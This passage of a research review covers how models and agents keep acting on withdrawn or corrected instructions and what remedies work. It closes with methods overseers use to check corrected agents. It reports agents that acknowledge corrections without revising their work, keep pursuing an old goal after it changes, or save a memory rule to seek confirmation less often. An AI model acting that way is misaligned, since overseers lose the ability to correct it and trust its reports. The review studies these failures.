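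The most advanced models also give in under longer pressure. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that all the models tested in autumn 2025 eventually dropped claims they should have kept. A few months later, some of their successors withstood the social pressure that had worked before but gave in to other kinds of argument.

Telling a model to look out for errors helps only partly. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers added false statements to questions that models could otherwise answer correctly, and told the models to correct any misinformation. The models corrected the facts in 48% of cases and still followed the false statement in 31%.

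### Agreeing without fully revising

The same model can give in easily and yet keep using what someone has withdrawn. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured both tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then offered advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. They showed the model its first answer in half of the conditions and replaced that answer with "xx" in the others.

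Keeping Gemma 3 12B's own answer in the context made the model less likely to change it. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Some of the changes to hidden answers were random, because the model sometimes answers the same question differently. When the answer was visible, the model changed it only if the advice contradicted it.

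Kumaran and colleagues found that the same models overreacted to contradiction, giving opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. If an adviser is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, agreement should multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 70/30, and disagreement should divide them by the same number.

Both forces can act in the same conversation. Right after a user objects, the objection is the last thing in the context and the model is replying to it, so the model is likely to give in. When it later returns to the task, its earlier answers are still in the context and nobody is repeating the objection. The results in *RefuteBench 2.0* (2025) fit this pattern. GPT-4o scored 4.69 for following a lasting correction straight after receiving it, but 4.04 after answering three unrelated questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by up to 1.32 points, depending on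 the task.

Whether a correction supplies the right answer may also matter. The model can simply repeat the answer if the message says "the answer is B", but has to find one without help if the message only says "A was wrong". In *Not One Belief* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept giving wrong answers to 81 trivia questions. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. When the user's message was only a form of "I don't know", the model corrected 5 of the 81 answers. This is partly to be expected, since a model that hasn't learned the answer can hardly produce it without help.

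Adopting an answer doesn't mean the model has settled on it, either. In the same study, researchers measured Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in several ways as the user kept talking. Its stated confidence fell even when its accuracy was improving, but the probability it assigned to the wording of its own answer often rose on the same turns.

Models may mainly adopt whatever the latest message supplies, which would lead them to accept a wrong replacement too easily and handle a bare retraction badly. All the experiments on over-acceptance supplied another answer, if only by implication, as when rejecting "yes" left only "no". In Dhanda's puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B always responded correctly when support was added but never when it was removed. People, too, often give up a false belief about what caused an event more readily when they are given another cause. This explanation is still a conjecture because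 no experiment has given the same models the same correction with and without a replacement.

Lin and colleagues argue that an assistant has to keep track of which assumptions are tentative, confirmed or discarded. Without doing this, a model can agree with every objection and still keep work based on a discarded assumption, as in the share-price program.

### When doubt is reasonable

According to the rationality defence of the continued influence effect, people are right to keep some belief in a retracted claim, because the retraction may be false. The same argument applies to models when the correction concerns a fact. A model that reads about a warehouse fire can't check whether the closet held paint. It has one report that it did and another that it didn't, and ignoring either completely would be a mistake.

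Models take some account of how reliable a source is. In additional tests by Tang and Lin, models reversed their answers more often when the prompt described the disagreeing assistant as more reliable. But much of the evidence suggests that they don't weigh information carefully. Models have given opposing advice more weight than equally reliable supporting advice, and have treated an earlier score of 1.0 like one of 3.9. *BayesBench* (2026) compared seven open models with the predictions of Bayes' theorem and found another bias. When judging a social situation, the models favoured the user more if they had been talking with that user than if they had only read the same evidence.

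The defence is much weaker when users withdraw their own requirements. When a user says "Make it 2 bags, not 4", the order is for 2 bags because the user has said so, whereas a report of a fact could turn out to be wrong. The correction is better evidence of what the user wants now than the earlier request, which was evidence of what they wanted at the time.

Some doubt about a withdrawal can remain, because the user may have made a mistake, the message may come from someone else, or the requirement may belong to a developer whose instructions the user can't override. A withdrawn requirement can also still be evidence of the user's taste. Someone who asks for a cheap restaurant and then drops the price limit may still not want the most expensive one in town, so a model that suggests a mid-priced place has not necessarily failed.

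None of this justifies the clearest failures in the earlier experiments. Qwen3-8B often kept a useless function after the user had withdrawn the demand for it. The function's only purpose was to satisfy that demand, so the demand was not evidence of any wider preference. Even a model that assigned a 40% chance to the withdrawal being a mistake should have left the function out, because that would still probably be the right choice. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Luna had no reason to calculate with a pay rate that the user had rejected.

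Some corrections lie between these two cases because the speaker can decide whether information should be used but not whether it is true. For example, an operator may tell a model judge to disregard an earlier score that was in fact accurate. The judge may reasonably still believe that the score is evidence about the text, much as a juror may believe inadmissible evidence, but it should not let that belief affect the grade.

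Speakers also have authority over what they meant to imply. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a speaker takes back an implied meaning. In one example, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it. Aya then takes this back by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now.

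The researchers used 271 such items and counted a withdrawal as recognized if it lowered the model's probability for the implied belief by any amount. Even by this lenient measure, the models did worse than people, especially on real conversations. Qwen3-32B fell short even when the speaker denied the implied belief outright and the model could reason first. Caution can't explain these failures. Aya is only guessing about Cai, so Bo may reasonably keep some of his belief, but it should at least weaken.

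An experiment could separate reasonable doubt about a correction from a failure to use it by presenting the same content in two ways. In one version, a report says that a shipment contains four crates and a later report denies it. In the other, a user orders four crates and then cancels the order. If models are weighing the correction's reliability, the number four should keep some influence after the conflicting reports but almost none after the cancelled order.

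## Ways to remove the influence, and how well they work

An instruction should stop affecting the model's output once the user cancels it. Users and developers can try to achieve this by telling the model more firmly to drop the old content, restating what now holds, removing the old content from the context, or training the model to handle it.

Researchers tested several of these remedies only in conversations where the user reveals a task piece by piece and never withdraws anything. A better score in such a test shows that the remedy helps with long conversations, but not that it weakens the influence of withdrawn content.

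### Telling the model to start again

Simply telling a model to forget earlier content has worked poorly. One such instruction barely helped models that had to report the latest of many values, and another failed to stop an earlier score from lowering GPT-4.1's new grade. Lin and colleagues also told the model what to do instead. After the user clarified an ambiguous request, they instructed the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild its answer from the clarified requirement, a method they call rollback.

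The instruction raised the success rate from 17.5% to 27.5% and lowered the average contamination score from 0.100 to 0. Both percentages fit a sample of 40 (7 and 11 successes). If that was the sample size, the improvement could easily be due to chance. The model still failed almost three quarters of the tasks, even though no trace of the old reading was measured, so most of these failures must have had another cause. Lin and colleagues present the test as a small check on their idea that models patch an old answer instead of rebuilding it, and they warn against treating the instruction as a general solution.

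The instruction also can't guarantee a fresh start, because the first draft stays in the context, where the model can copy from it. The model has less to undo if it never writes that draft. Lin and colleagues compared four ways of handling an ambiguous request. When the model answered immediately, it committed to a wrong reading in 40.0% of cases, and the average contamination score was 1.20. Listing its assumptions before answering reduced these figures to 27.3% and 0.82. When it asked a question first, it never committed to a wrong reading, but the average contamination score was still 0.40. Both figures were zero only under a two-phase policy, in which the model first settles what the user means and then writes a new answer from the clarified request.

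Judging by the percentages, each policy was probably tested on only about ten conversations, so the exact ranking is uncertain. If the 0.40 is real, an ambiguous request can leave traces even when the model has never acted on the wrong reading.

Under the two-phase policy, the model keeps asking questions as long as any open detail would change the answer by more than some threshold. This prevents mistakes only where the model can see the ambiguity in advance. A user who orders 4 bags and later wants 2 made a clear request the first time, and no question would have revealed the change. All the test requests were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment can't measure how often such a model would ask needless questions.

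### Restating what now holds

Users can also leave the old content in place and restate the current requirements correctly beside it. This gives the current values another, more recent mention, which should increase the model's attention to them relative to the old ones.

Laban and Hayashi tested two ways of restating the task in conversations that revealed it piece by piece. In one, the user restated the whole task in an extra message at the end. In the other, every message repeated everything the user had said so far. Tack and colleagues used conversations where the user's request changed, and restated the current request in every message. The table compares accuracy in percent with the restatement, without it, and in the clean condition.

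| Model and task | Restatement | Without it | With it | Clean | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, four kinds of task | At the end | 59.1 | 76.6 | 90.9 | 55% |
| GPT-4o, four kinds of task | In every message | 59.1 | 65.3 | 90.9 | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini, four kinds of task | At the end | 50.4 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini, four kinds of task | In every message | 50.4 | 61.8 | 84.4 | 34% |
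| GPT 5.5, database queries after task switches | In every message | 65 | 75 | 80 | 67% |

The restatement at the end looks more effective than it is, because it also gives the model another attempt at a task it may have failed. It is hard to use in practice, since nobody knows which message will be the last. Repeating everything in each message avoids that problem but recovered much less.

In the last row, which covers task switches, revisions had lowered GPT 5.5's score by only 3 points, so restating the request could hardly raise it much. Tack and colleagues also tried reminding the model to reread the conversation, which helped less than stating the current request. With either method, GPT 5.5 stayed below its clean score in every kind of conversation they tested.

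In these experiments, the researchers already knew the correct requirements, but a system used in real conversations has to work them out. Zhang and colleagues built StateForge, which uses a second model, the tracker, to do this. After each user message, the tracker updates a list of the requirements in force. The list separates what the user said from what the model concluded, so when the user withdraws a requirement, the tracker can also delete any conclusions based on it. The software inserts the list just before the user's newest message, and a final check makes the main model answer again if its output has the wrong format.

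On IntentFlux conversations of medium difficulty, StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 0.367 to 0.467 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.030 to 0.171). The clean score was 0.778, so StateForge recovered about a quarter of the loss. Part of the remaining loss comes from the tracker's mistakes, since an exact list of requirements raised the score to 0.549.

It is unclear whether the list caused the improvement. In a second run, Zhang and colleagues compared StateForge with two ordinary recaps of the conversation that used as many model calls and as much text. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441, and neither recap's score differed from StateForge's by a statistically significant amount. A plain recap may work just as well, though 125 tasks may be too few to detect a moderate difference.

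A poor tracker can lower the main model's score. When a model with 2 billion weights kept the list, the main model scored 0.156, far below the 0.367 it scored in a different run with no list. The main model apparently relies on a list placed just before its answer, even when the list is wrong. With trackers of 9 billion weights or more, it scored between 0.366 and 0.428, and none of these scores differed significantly from the score with the largest tracker.

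### Why a summary can preserve the problem

Compaction, which replaces old messages with a summary, made little difference on its own when Zhang and colleagues tested two existing tools that do it. They used the same conversations and main model as for StateForge. The model scored 0.367 without either tool, 0.354 with Deep Agents, which keeps a rolling summary, and 0.392 with OpenHarness, which compacts the history in two phases. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

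In tests by Lin and colleagues, replacing the conversation with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but it also strengthened the traces of old readings, raising the average contamination score from 0.177 to 0.228. A summary can thus improve performance on the task as a whole while making a particular mistake harder to correct.

This can happen because summaries tend to record what people said but not whether it still holds. Suppose a user says that a company party might be outdoors, and the assistant starts planning for tents. If the software then summarizes the conversation, the summary may include "outdoor party", turning a possibility into a fact. When the user later moves the party indoors, the correction has to override a firmer claim than the user made.

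A summary written after the correction can also go wrong. It may mention both outdoors and indoors without saying which came last. Or it may correctly say "indoor party" but still list $2,000 for tents in the budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that such conclusions survive because they look consistent with the rest of the summary. The budget doesn't show that the tents depended on a plan the user has dropped.

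Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of summaries turned an open question into a settled one, while 5.0% were contaminated by the wrong reading. Lost uncertainty is harder to notice than an outright error because everything in the summary may look reasonable.

More structured notes did no better. Lin and colleagues had the models keep a ledger with a single current interpretation of the task, which raised the contamination score to 0.295. Such a ledger has no place for open questions, so the model has to settle them too early. Listing several possible interpretations was worse still, with a score of 1.029, because the procedure never removed rejected interpretations from the list and the model kept seeing them.

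Increasing the number of interpretations from one to five raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 4.7% to 19.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 22.6% to 5.0%.

Lin and colleagues recommend labelling each assumption as tentative, confirmed or discarded, and such labels might prevent some of these mistakes. StateForge similarly separates statements from conclusions. But neither team compared otherwise identical summaries with and without such labels, so the benefit of the labels themselves is unknown.

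### Starting a new conversation

Starting a new conversation removes both the withdrawn request and the model's replies to it. Laban and Hayashi recommend asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then taking the result to a new conversation. In their experiments, models did almost as well with all the details listed in one message as with the original instruction. Of the remedies here, this one comes closest to the clean condition, because a new conversation with a correct request is itself a clean condition.

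However, the researchers wrote those lists from complete instructions. A list that a model writes at the end of a confused conversation is a summary, and it can contain the same kinds of errors as other summaries. If it includes a withdrawn requirement, that requirement will appear current in the new conversation, with no trace of the correction.

Making the model's output less random does not work as well as starting again. With randomness at its lowest setting, the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs on the same task was 2.8 points when the model got the whole instruction at once, but still around 30 points in conversations. Small differences in an early reply can change the rest of a conversation.

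Developers can also remove part of the history. Huang and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the latest exchange between user and model. The answers were often as good as those produced with the full history, with about an eighth of the text. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages made sense without any history.

Summarizing the model's replies leaves the user's withdrawn request in the context. Keeping only the latest exchange removes the request once it is old enough, but also removes the correction. If the model's latest reply still contains something based on the request, the context will no longer show that it is wrong.

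### Finding the mistake and deleting only that

Starting again also discards everything the model got right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes Loci, a method for estimating which earlier inference caused a failure. It applies to an assistant that narrows down a fixed set of options, such as flights, by recording one requirement after another. When the user rejects a proposal, one of those records may be wrong, but the assistant can't tell which from the rejection alone.

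Loci considers what each remaining option would imply. If the user really wanted a particular flight, then every recorded requirement that rules out this flight must be a mistake. The score of requirement i is the total probability of the options it rules out:

c_i = Σ_x b(x) · (1 − ℓ_i(x))

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants option x, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if x satisfies requirement i as the assistant recorded it and 0 if it doesn't. To find b(x), Loci multiplies x's initial probability by ρ for each recorded requirement that x satisfies and by (1 − ρ) · q for each one that x violates. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Here ρ is the assumed chance that a record is correct, and q is a weight for how well a mistake would explain the record.

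Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant mistakenly records "before 6 p.m." Morosini and colleagues use this misreading as an example, but the flights and numbers are invented. The assistant also correctly records that the flight should be nonstop and cost less than $300. It proposes the only flight that fits all three records, and the user rejects it. Four flights remain, all equally likely at first. With ρ = 0.9 and q = 1, their probabilities are as follows.

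| Flight | Records it violates | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 p.m., nonstop, $280 | Departure time | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 8 p.m., nonstop, $240 | Departure time | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 2 p.m., one stop, $200 | Nonstop | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 | 32% |
| 9 p.m., nonstop, $400 | Departure time and price | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 4% |

The departure time rules out the first, second and fourth flights, so its score is 0.32 + 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.68. The nonstop requirement scores 0.32 and the price limit 0.04. The scores add up to slightly more than 1 because more than one record can be wrong.

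The software then keeps records with low scores, deletes those with high scores, and asks the user about those in between. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, it asks whether the user wants to leave before 6 p.m. The user says no, so the software deletes that record and keeps the other two. The evening flights become available again.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci in games of Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B as both the assistant and the user. They counted the extra questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant needed after its first wrong guess. With Loci, the assistant needed between 4.0 and 10.8 on average, depending on whether the hidden item was an animal, a food, an object or a place. With the best simpler method, which checked the most recent records first, it needed between 18.6 and 23.7, so Loci reduced these extra steps by 46% to 79%.

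Loci also did better than asking Llama 3.1 8B to find its own mistakes. When the assistant checked every suspect record with the user, following Loci's ranking instead of the model's lowered the cost by 41.1%. The misunderstanding that caused an error may prevent the model from recognizing it.

Starting again took by far the most extra interactions in these games, 41.8 on average, compared with 8.1 for Loci. The restarted assistant knew only that its last guess was wrong and had to ask all its questions again. A user who opens a new conversation with a consolidated request supplies the same information in one message, so this result does not contradict the advice to do that. In a second test, with dialogues about bookings such as hotels, each question recovered an exact requirement, and restarting took 3.2 interactions, not much more than the 2.6 for Loci.

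Loci is designed for users whose preferences stay the same, so it would treat a new preference as evidence that the assistant had misunderstood an earlier message. It also needs a complete set of options and an explicit list of records that software can delete, and an ordinary chat has neither. When a user openly withdraws a requirement, there is no need to search for the faulty record. The harder task is to find everything the model based on that requirement, and Loci doesn't track which inferences depend on which.

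### Training models on the clean version

All these methods require extra work during the conversation. Training could make that work unnecessary. Most models already do well when they get the whole task at once, and self-distillation builds on this ability. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a clean version of the task. Another copy, the student, sees the messy conversation and learns to give the answers the teacher would give.

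Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, applied this idea to mathematics problems that users reveal piece by piece. They first trained models to wait or ask for missing details, which made the models too hesitant, and then used self-distillation to improve the final answers. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their original accuracy on problems given in a single message. Training can therefore largely correct the loss from gradual disclosure, at least in small models and simple mathematics.

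*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove the influence of the model's own replies. Before the final answer, the teacher sees the user's messages so far but none of the model's earlier replies, so it can't pick up mistakes from them. For the final answer, it also sees a complete statement of the task. This method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in conversations from 52.8% to 66.1% and changed its accuracy on single messages by at most 2.3 points in any kind of task.

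Neither study included withdrawn requirements. The second method would need changes to handle them, because the teacher would still see a withdrawn requirement in the user's messages and could be influenced by it too.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on conversations in which requirements were withdrawn or replaced. In the training examples, a teacher model updated the list of requirements as part of its reasoning. This method, called thinking distillation, raised the model's score on changing conversations from 0.296 to 0.461 without an external tracker. Its score in the clean condition fell from 0.745 to 0.718, so the gap between the two narrowed from 0.449 to 0.257. They also trained the 2-billion-parameter tracker, which raised the whole system's score from 0.266 to 0.445, about as high as with a 122-billion-parameter tracker.

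The most direct attempt to teach models about withdrawn content is Intent-OPSD, by Chen and colleagues, the team behind the onion problem and the other Intent-Eval tasks. Their teacher sees only the task that remains in force. If the user suggests 2 bags of onions and rejects the idea, the teacher gets the problem with 4 bags, and if the user accepts it, the teacher gets the problem with 2. The student sees the whole conversation and writes an answer. For each word or piece of a word in that answer, the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next piece. It then adjusts the student to reduce the average difference

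L = (1/n) · Σ_t JS(p_t, q_t)

where n is the length of the answer, p_t and q_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position t, and JS is a measure of distance that is zero when they agree. After training, the student works without the teacher.

Average accuracy across four models and four kinds of task rose from 40.31% to 51.12%. The table breaks this down by type of conversation. It also includes ordinary fine-tuning, in which the models learned to reproduce the teacher's finished answers.

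| Conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 46.10 | 55.57 | 59.42 |
| Two neutral questions | 42.71 | 51.83 | 55.55 |
| Proposal accepted | 40.96 | 43.03 | 50.93 |
| Proposal rejected | 31.46 | 39.13 | 38.57 |

Intent-OPSD training improved the models in every type of conversation, but least where the user rejected a proposal. Before training, accuracy was 11.25 points lower after a rejected proposal than after two neutral questions. After training, it was 16.98 points lower. The training therefore did not make the models less sensitive to rejected content. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the smaller improvement, because all four types of conversation counted equally in training.

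Repeated rejections show the same pattern. Four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.77 points in the untrained models and by 25.40 points in the trained models, although the trained models still scored higher (35.22% against 26.81%).

The gains also varied by task. Accuracy rose by 21.46 points in tool calls but only by about 2 points in coding, where a program can fail for many reasons besides using the wrong requirement. In one case, training did clear harm, lowering Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems with a rejected proposal from 37.86% to 23.30%.

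This method would be harder to apply to real conversations. Chen and colleagues could give the teacher the right task because they had written the conversations and knew which requirements remained in force. In real conversations, someone would first have to work out which requirements still applied, and any mistake would train the model to follow one that the user had withdrawn.

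## What this means for overseers who correct agents in conversation

An overseer who corrects an agent usually wants it to behave from then on as if it had never received the mistaken instruction. The agent's acknowledgement doesn't show that it will, because models sometimes acknowledge a correction without fully revising their work. A result that satisfies the new instruction doesn't show it either, since the old instruction may have determined which options the agent considered.

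A better check is to give the final instructions to a fresh copy of the agent and compare its results with the original's. The copy uses the same model and tools but has never seen the conversation, so it provides a baseline for this one task without the conversation's influence.

### Comparing the agent with a fresh copy

The copy should start with the files as they were before the mistaken instruction, along with any facts the agent has since learned from outside. It should not see the agent's notes or memory. It also needs to work on duplicates or with read-only access. Otherwise, it may send the same emails and make the same purchases again.

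Two runs can differ by chance, so several copies are better than one. If three copies agree with each other but not with the corrected agent, something in the agent's history probably caused the difference. The cause may be the length of the conversation rather than the withdrawn instruction, but either is a reason to redo the work. The check can't reveal mistakes that the agent and its copies share.

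Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, made this comparison on a large scale, with multiple-choice questions and seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then told the model to ignore the argument and answer from factual knowledge. Unlike the earlier studies of factual corrections, this one has all three conditions needed to calculate R, the share of the influence that remains after the correction. In the main results, which cover four of the models, R ranged from 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about common misconceptions to 0.80 for Mistral-7B on harder exam questions.

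Shnaidman also applied a strict test of recovery, in which five measures, including accuracy and the probability of the wrong answer, had to return almost to their values in the clean condition. Seven models each answered two sets of questions, giving 14 combinations. The model recovered in 2 of these when the user admitted that the claim was wrong, in 11 when a neutral summary replaced the conversation, and in all 14 when the software deleted the conversation. The last result is almost guaranteed, since the model then sees practically the same text as in the clean condition. The models are also small, and few overseers need such a complete recovery. Still, the contrast suggests that overseers can't rely on an explicit admission of error to undo a claim's influence as well as removing the old text does.

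Overseers can also copy the agent along with its conversation and ask the copy which instruction is in force, though a correct answer doesn't show that the old instruction has stopped influencing the agent. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved the context at 12 points in a 9,643-step coding session, questioned a copy at each point and then discarded the copy. Questioning the working agent would have added the questions to its context and might have changed what it did next.

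### Corrections during web tasks

Zou and colleagues measured how much corrections change the results of working agents, using 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The user's message usually arrived after the agent had taken 60% of the number of actions it had needed for the original request.

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent met the final request, calculated from the published counts. Agents in the columns marked "not told" never received the change.

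| Model | Revision, not told | Revision, told | Retraction, not told | Retraction, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 41.2 | 26.1 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 37.0 | 17.6 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.8 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.6 | 26.1 | 20.0 | 28.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 19.4 |

Corrections helped every model. Telling agents about a retraction helped less than telling them about a revision, mainly because agents often succeeded without being told of the retraction. Apparently, the extra requirement that the user later dropped didn't always change the outcome.

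Even the best model failed almost half of the corrected tasks, but we can't tell how many of these failures came from the old request, because there was no control condition without it. A separate test of whether late messages do more harm is of little help to an overseer deciding how urgently to step in. It apparently used messages that added to the request rather than correcting it, and its published table repeats identical rows for different models.

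An old assumption can persist outside an agent's context. In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip would start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent could acknowledge this and still report times for the wrong route, because the "From" field on the map page contained the old starting point. Clearing the agent's context would not have changed the field. A successful agent changed it and had the site recalculate the route.

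### Influence that outlives the conversation

Agents also store information in plans, project files and memory systems, which save facts from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems forget a fact when the user asks. Its benchmark, published in October 2026, contains 50 invented users and 135 requests, such as to delete a home address or replace an old fact with a new one. The paper tests six memory systems and models given the whole history in context.

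Each set of conversations had a matching version without the requests to forget, so a system could not get credit for forgetting something it had never stored. To pass, a system had to stop giving out the fact, resist attempts to extract it and keep unrelated facts. In most cases it also had to show that it could still learn a similar fact. No system passed on more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%).

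This standard is strict because one wrong answer fails the whole request. A system that answered each of ten questions correctly 80% of the time would pass only about 11% of requests. But the systems did badly even on direct questions alone. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model, the memory system Mem0 had forgotten the fact in only 8.5% of cases and LangMem in 37.9%. LangMem also deleted facts that nobody had asked it to delete, such as a user's street address.

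In some systems, a request to forget a stored fact cannot change or delete it. One system saves the request as just another message. Another turns each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them, so a later request leaves the old notes unchanged.

Replacing a fact worked much better. With GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, every system gave the new value in at least 61.9% of cases. However, the old value remained in storage, and no system resisted more than 30.5% of the attempts to extract it. The first figure matters more to an overseer who only wants the agent to use the right value, but the old value could also come up in a later task without anyone trying to extract it.

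An agent can also save a lasting rule that the overseer never meant to give it. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a session with the personal agent OpenClaw in which the user made remarks such as "For similar operations later, default to direct handling." The agent learned from the combined remarks, not from any single one, to ask for confirmation less often. It saved this habit in a file called MEMORY.md, where it could affect later sessions.

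Written work can pass on a mistake without endorsing it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had models write short articles from a mixture of accurate and false accounts. The articles then became source material for the next round in one condition and were replaced by outside material in the other. Reusing the articles raised the share that contained a complete false claim by 7.29 percentage points, but lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.33 points. When Liu removed the false details from earlier articles, the models mostly reproduced them in later ones anyway, perhaps because false accounts kept arriving from outside. The study concerned factual claims, not instructions, but it gives overseers a reason to check an agent's files for old content, even where the files describe that content as disputed.

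*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that deleting messages from an agent's history does not undo a payment or restore a setting the agent changed. It proposes tracing the agent's steps back to the point where they began to go wrong, then listing every change the agent has made since. Some of these changes need a further action to repair them, and others need a person to step in.

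### Correcting conduct and goals

When an overseer corrects a date or price, they can look for the old value in the particular parts of the task it affects. But a correction to the agent's behaviour, such as "clean temporary files before finishing", has to work in situations that nobody has described yet.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections of this kind, taken from real sessions with coding agents. Its 19 new tasks include 29 points where the agent should follow a preference that users had expressed before. Six models followed the preferences in 31.6% of cases without a reminder and in 55.0% when their context contained a list of rules based on past corrections. The figure rose to 70.1% when the rules came with explicit criteria and the software checked the agent's work against them.

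Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, and others treated it as less important than finishing the task. This resembles acknowledging a correction without revising behaviour, but an earlier instruction isn't necessarily the cause, because the agent may be falling back on its usual behaviour. Overseers should therefore check how agents behave on later tasks, using software where possible.

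Goals have received less study. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents run a simulated investment fund. The agents pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed their goal to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason at length first.

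The result is weaker evidence about corrections than it seems, because the researchers changed the goal by editing the standing instructions at the beginning of the context, without telling the agent that anything had changed. A model that failed to switch goals may not have detected the edit, whereas a correction in conversation would have announced the new goal.

In another experiment, the standing instructions told the agent from the start to reduce emissions at first and pursue profit later. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, ran the fund until after the goal changed, and then newer models took over. Most of them named the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks the fund already held. After the longer version of the first phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently adjusted the whole fund to the new goal within ten steps. Most models recovered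 fully in a simulated emergency room, where they only had to reorder a queue of patients. Adopting a new goal may be easier than finding and reversing everything done for the old one.

Menon and colleagues also tested user messages that contradicted the goal in the standing instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the standing instructions in every run. This protects agents from users who have no authority to change the goal, but it would also make agents ignore a legitimate correction that an overseer typed as an ordinary user. An overseer who wants to change the goal should therefore edit the standing instructions as well as announce the change in the conversation.

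Other studies concern an agent's manner more than its goals. Ding and colleagues found that after long coding sessions, many models talked more freely about personal preferences, such as a favourite programming language. A short reminder that an AI has no such preferences restored the usual answers in nearly all the models. But the reminder practically supplied those answers, so they don't show that the models returned to their earlier state. The size of the original change is also uncertain, because the models that graded the answers disagreed even about its average direction.

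*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that specific instructions about behaviour slowed the decline of a simulated character by 87%. However, the instructions and the final measurement were based on the same questionnaire items, so the model may have learned to match the questionnaire more than the character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness move models away from their usual assistant role, but it does not report whether a later correction brings them back. In the chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues studied, a final exchange of self-criticism only partly reversed the change in the model's internal state.

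None of these experiments gives an agent a wrong goal, corrects that goal in conversation, and then compares the agent with a fresh one that had the right goal from the start. There is therefore very little evidence on whether a later message can fully correct a goal.

### When to correct and when to start again

Developers' advice on correcting agents comes from experience, not controlled experiments. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, recommends correcting the agent as soon as it goes off track. If two corrections of the same problem fail, the guide advises users to clear the context and write a better first prompt that includes what they have learned, because the context is by then "polluted with failed approaches". Its tips for experienced users also recommend returning to planning when something goes wrong, rather than adjusting the work in progress.

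The guide says that a clean session with a better prompt almost always does better than a long one full of corrections, but it gives no measurements. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) supports part of the reasoning, at least for small models. When the context contained a failed tool call and its error message, the models repeated the call exactly on 19% of the test items, but they never wrote that call when the failed attempt was left out. Most of the effect came from the text of the call, and the error message made little difference.

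Claude Code can restore the conversation, the code or both to an earlier point. Restoring the conversation to a point before a mistaken instruction removes that instruction from the context, along with everything the agent wrote in response. Restoring the code undoes only the changes the agent made with its editing tools, so an overseer still has to check for changes made through the command line or by other programs.

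However, overseers often don't need to start again. In the web tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 was far more successful when it was told of a revision than when it carried on with the old request, and it used fewer actions on average (12.0 against 16.3). In other tests, two revisions lowered GPT 5.5's scores by only a few points. A correction takes one message, so it is worth trying first if the result is easy to check.

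Correcting an agent in the same conversation also keeps what it has learned about the task. Ding and colleagues found that agents chose the inputs for their next tool call more accurately when the context came from the same task than when it came from an unrelated session of similar length. The advantage almost disappeared when the next step belonged to a different task. It was also less certain when they counted missing or unreadable calls as failures.

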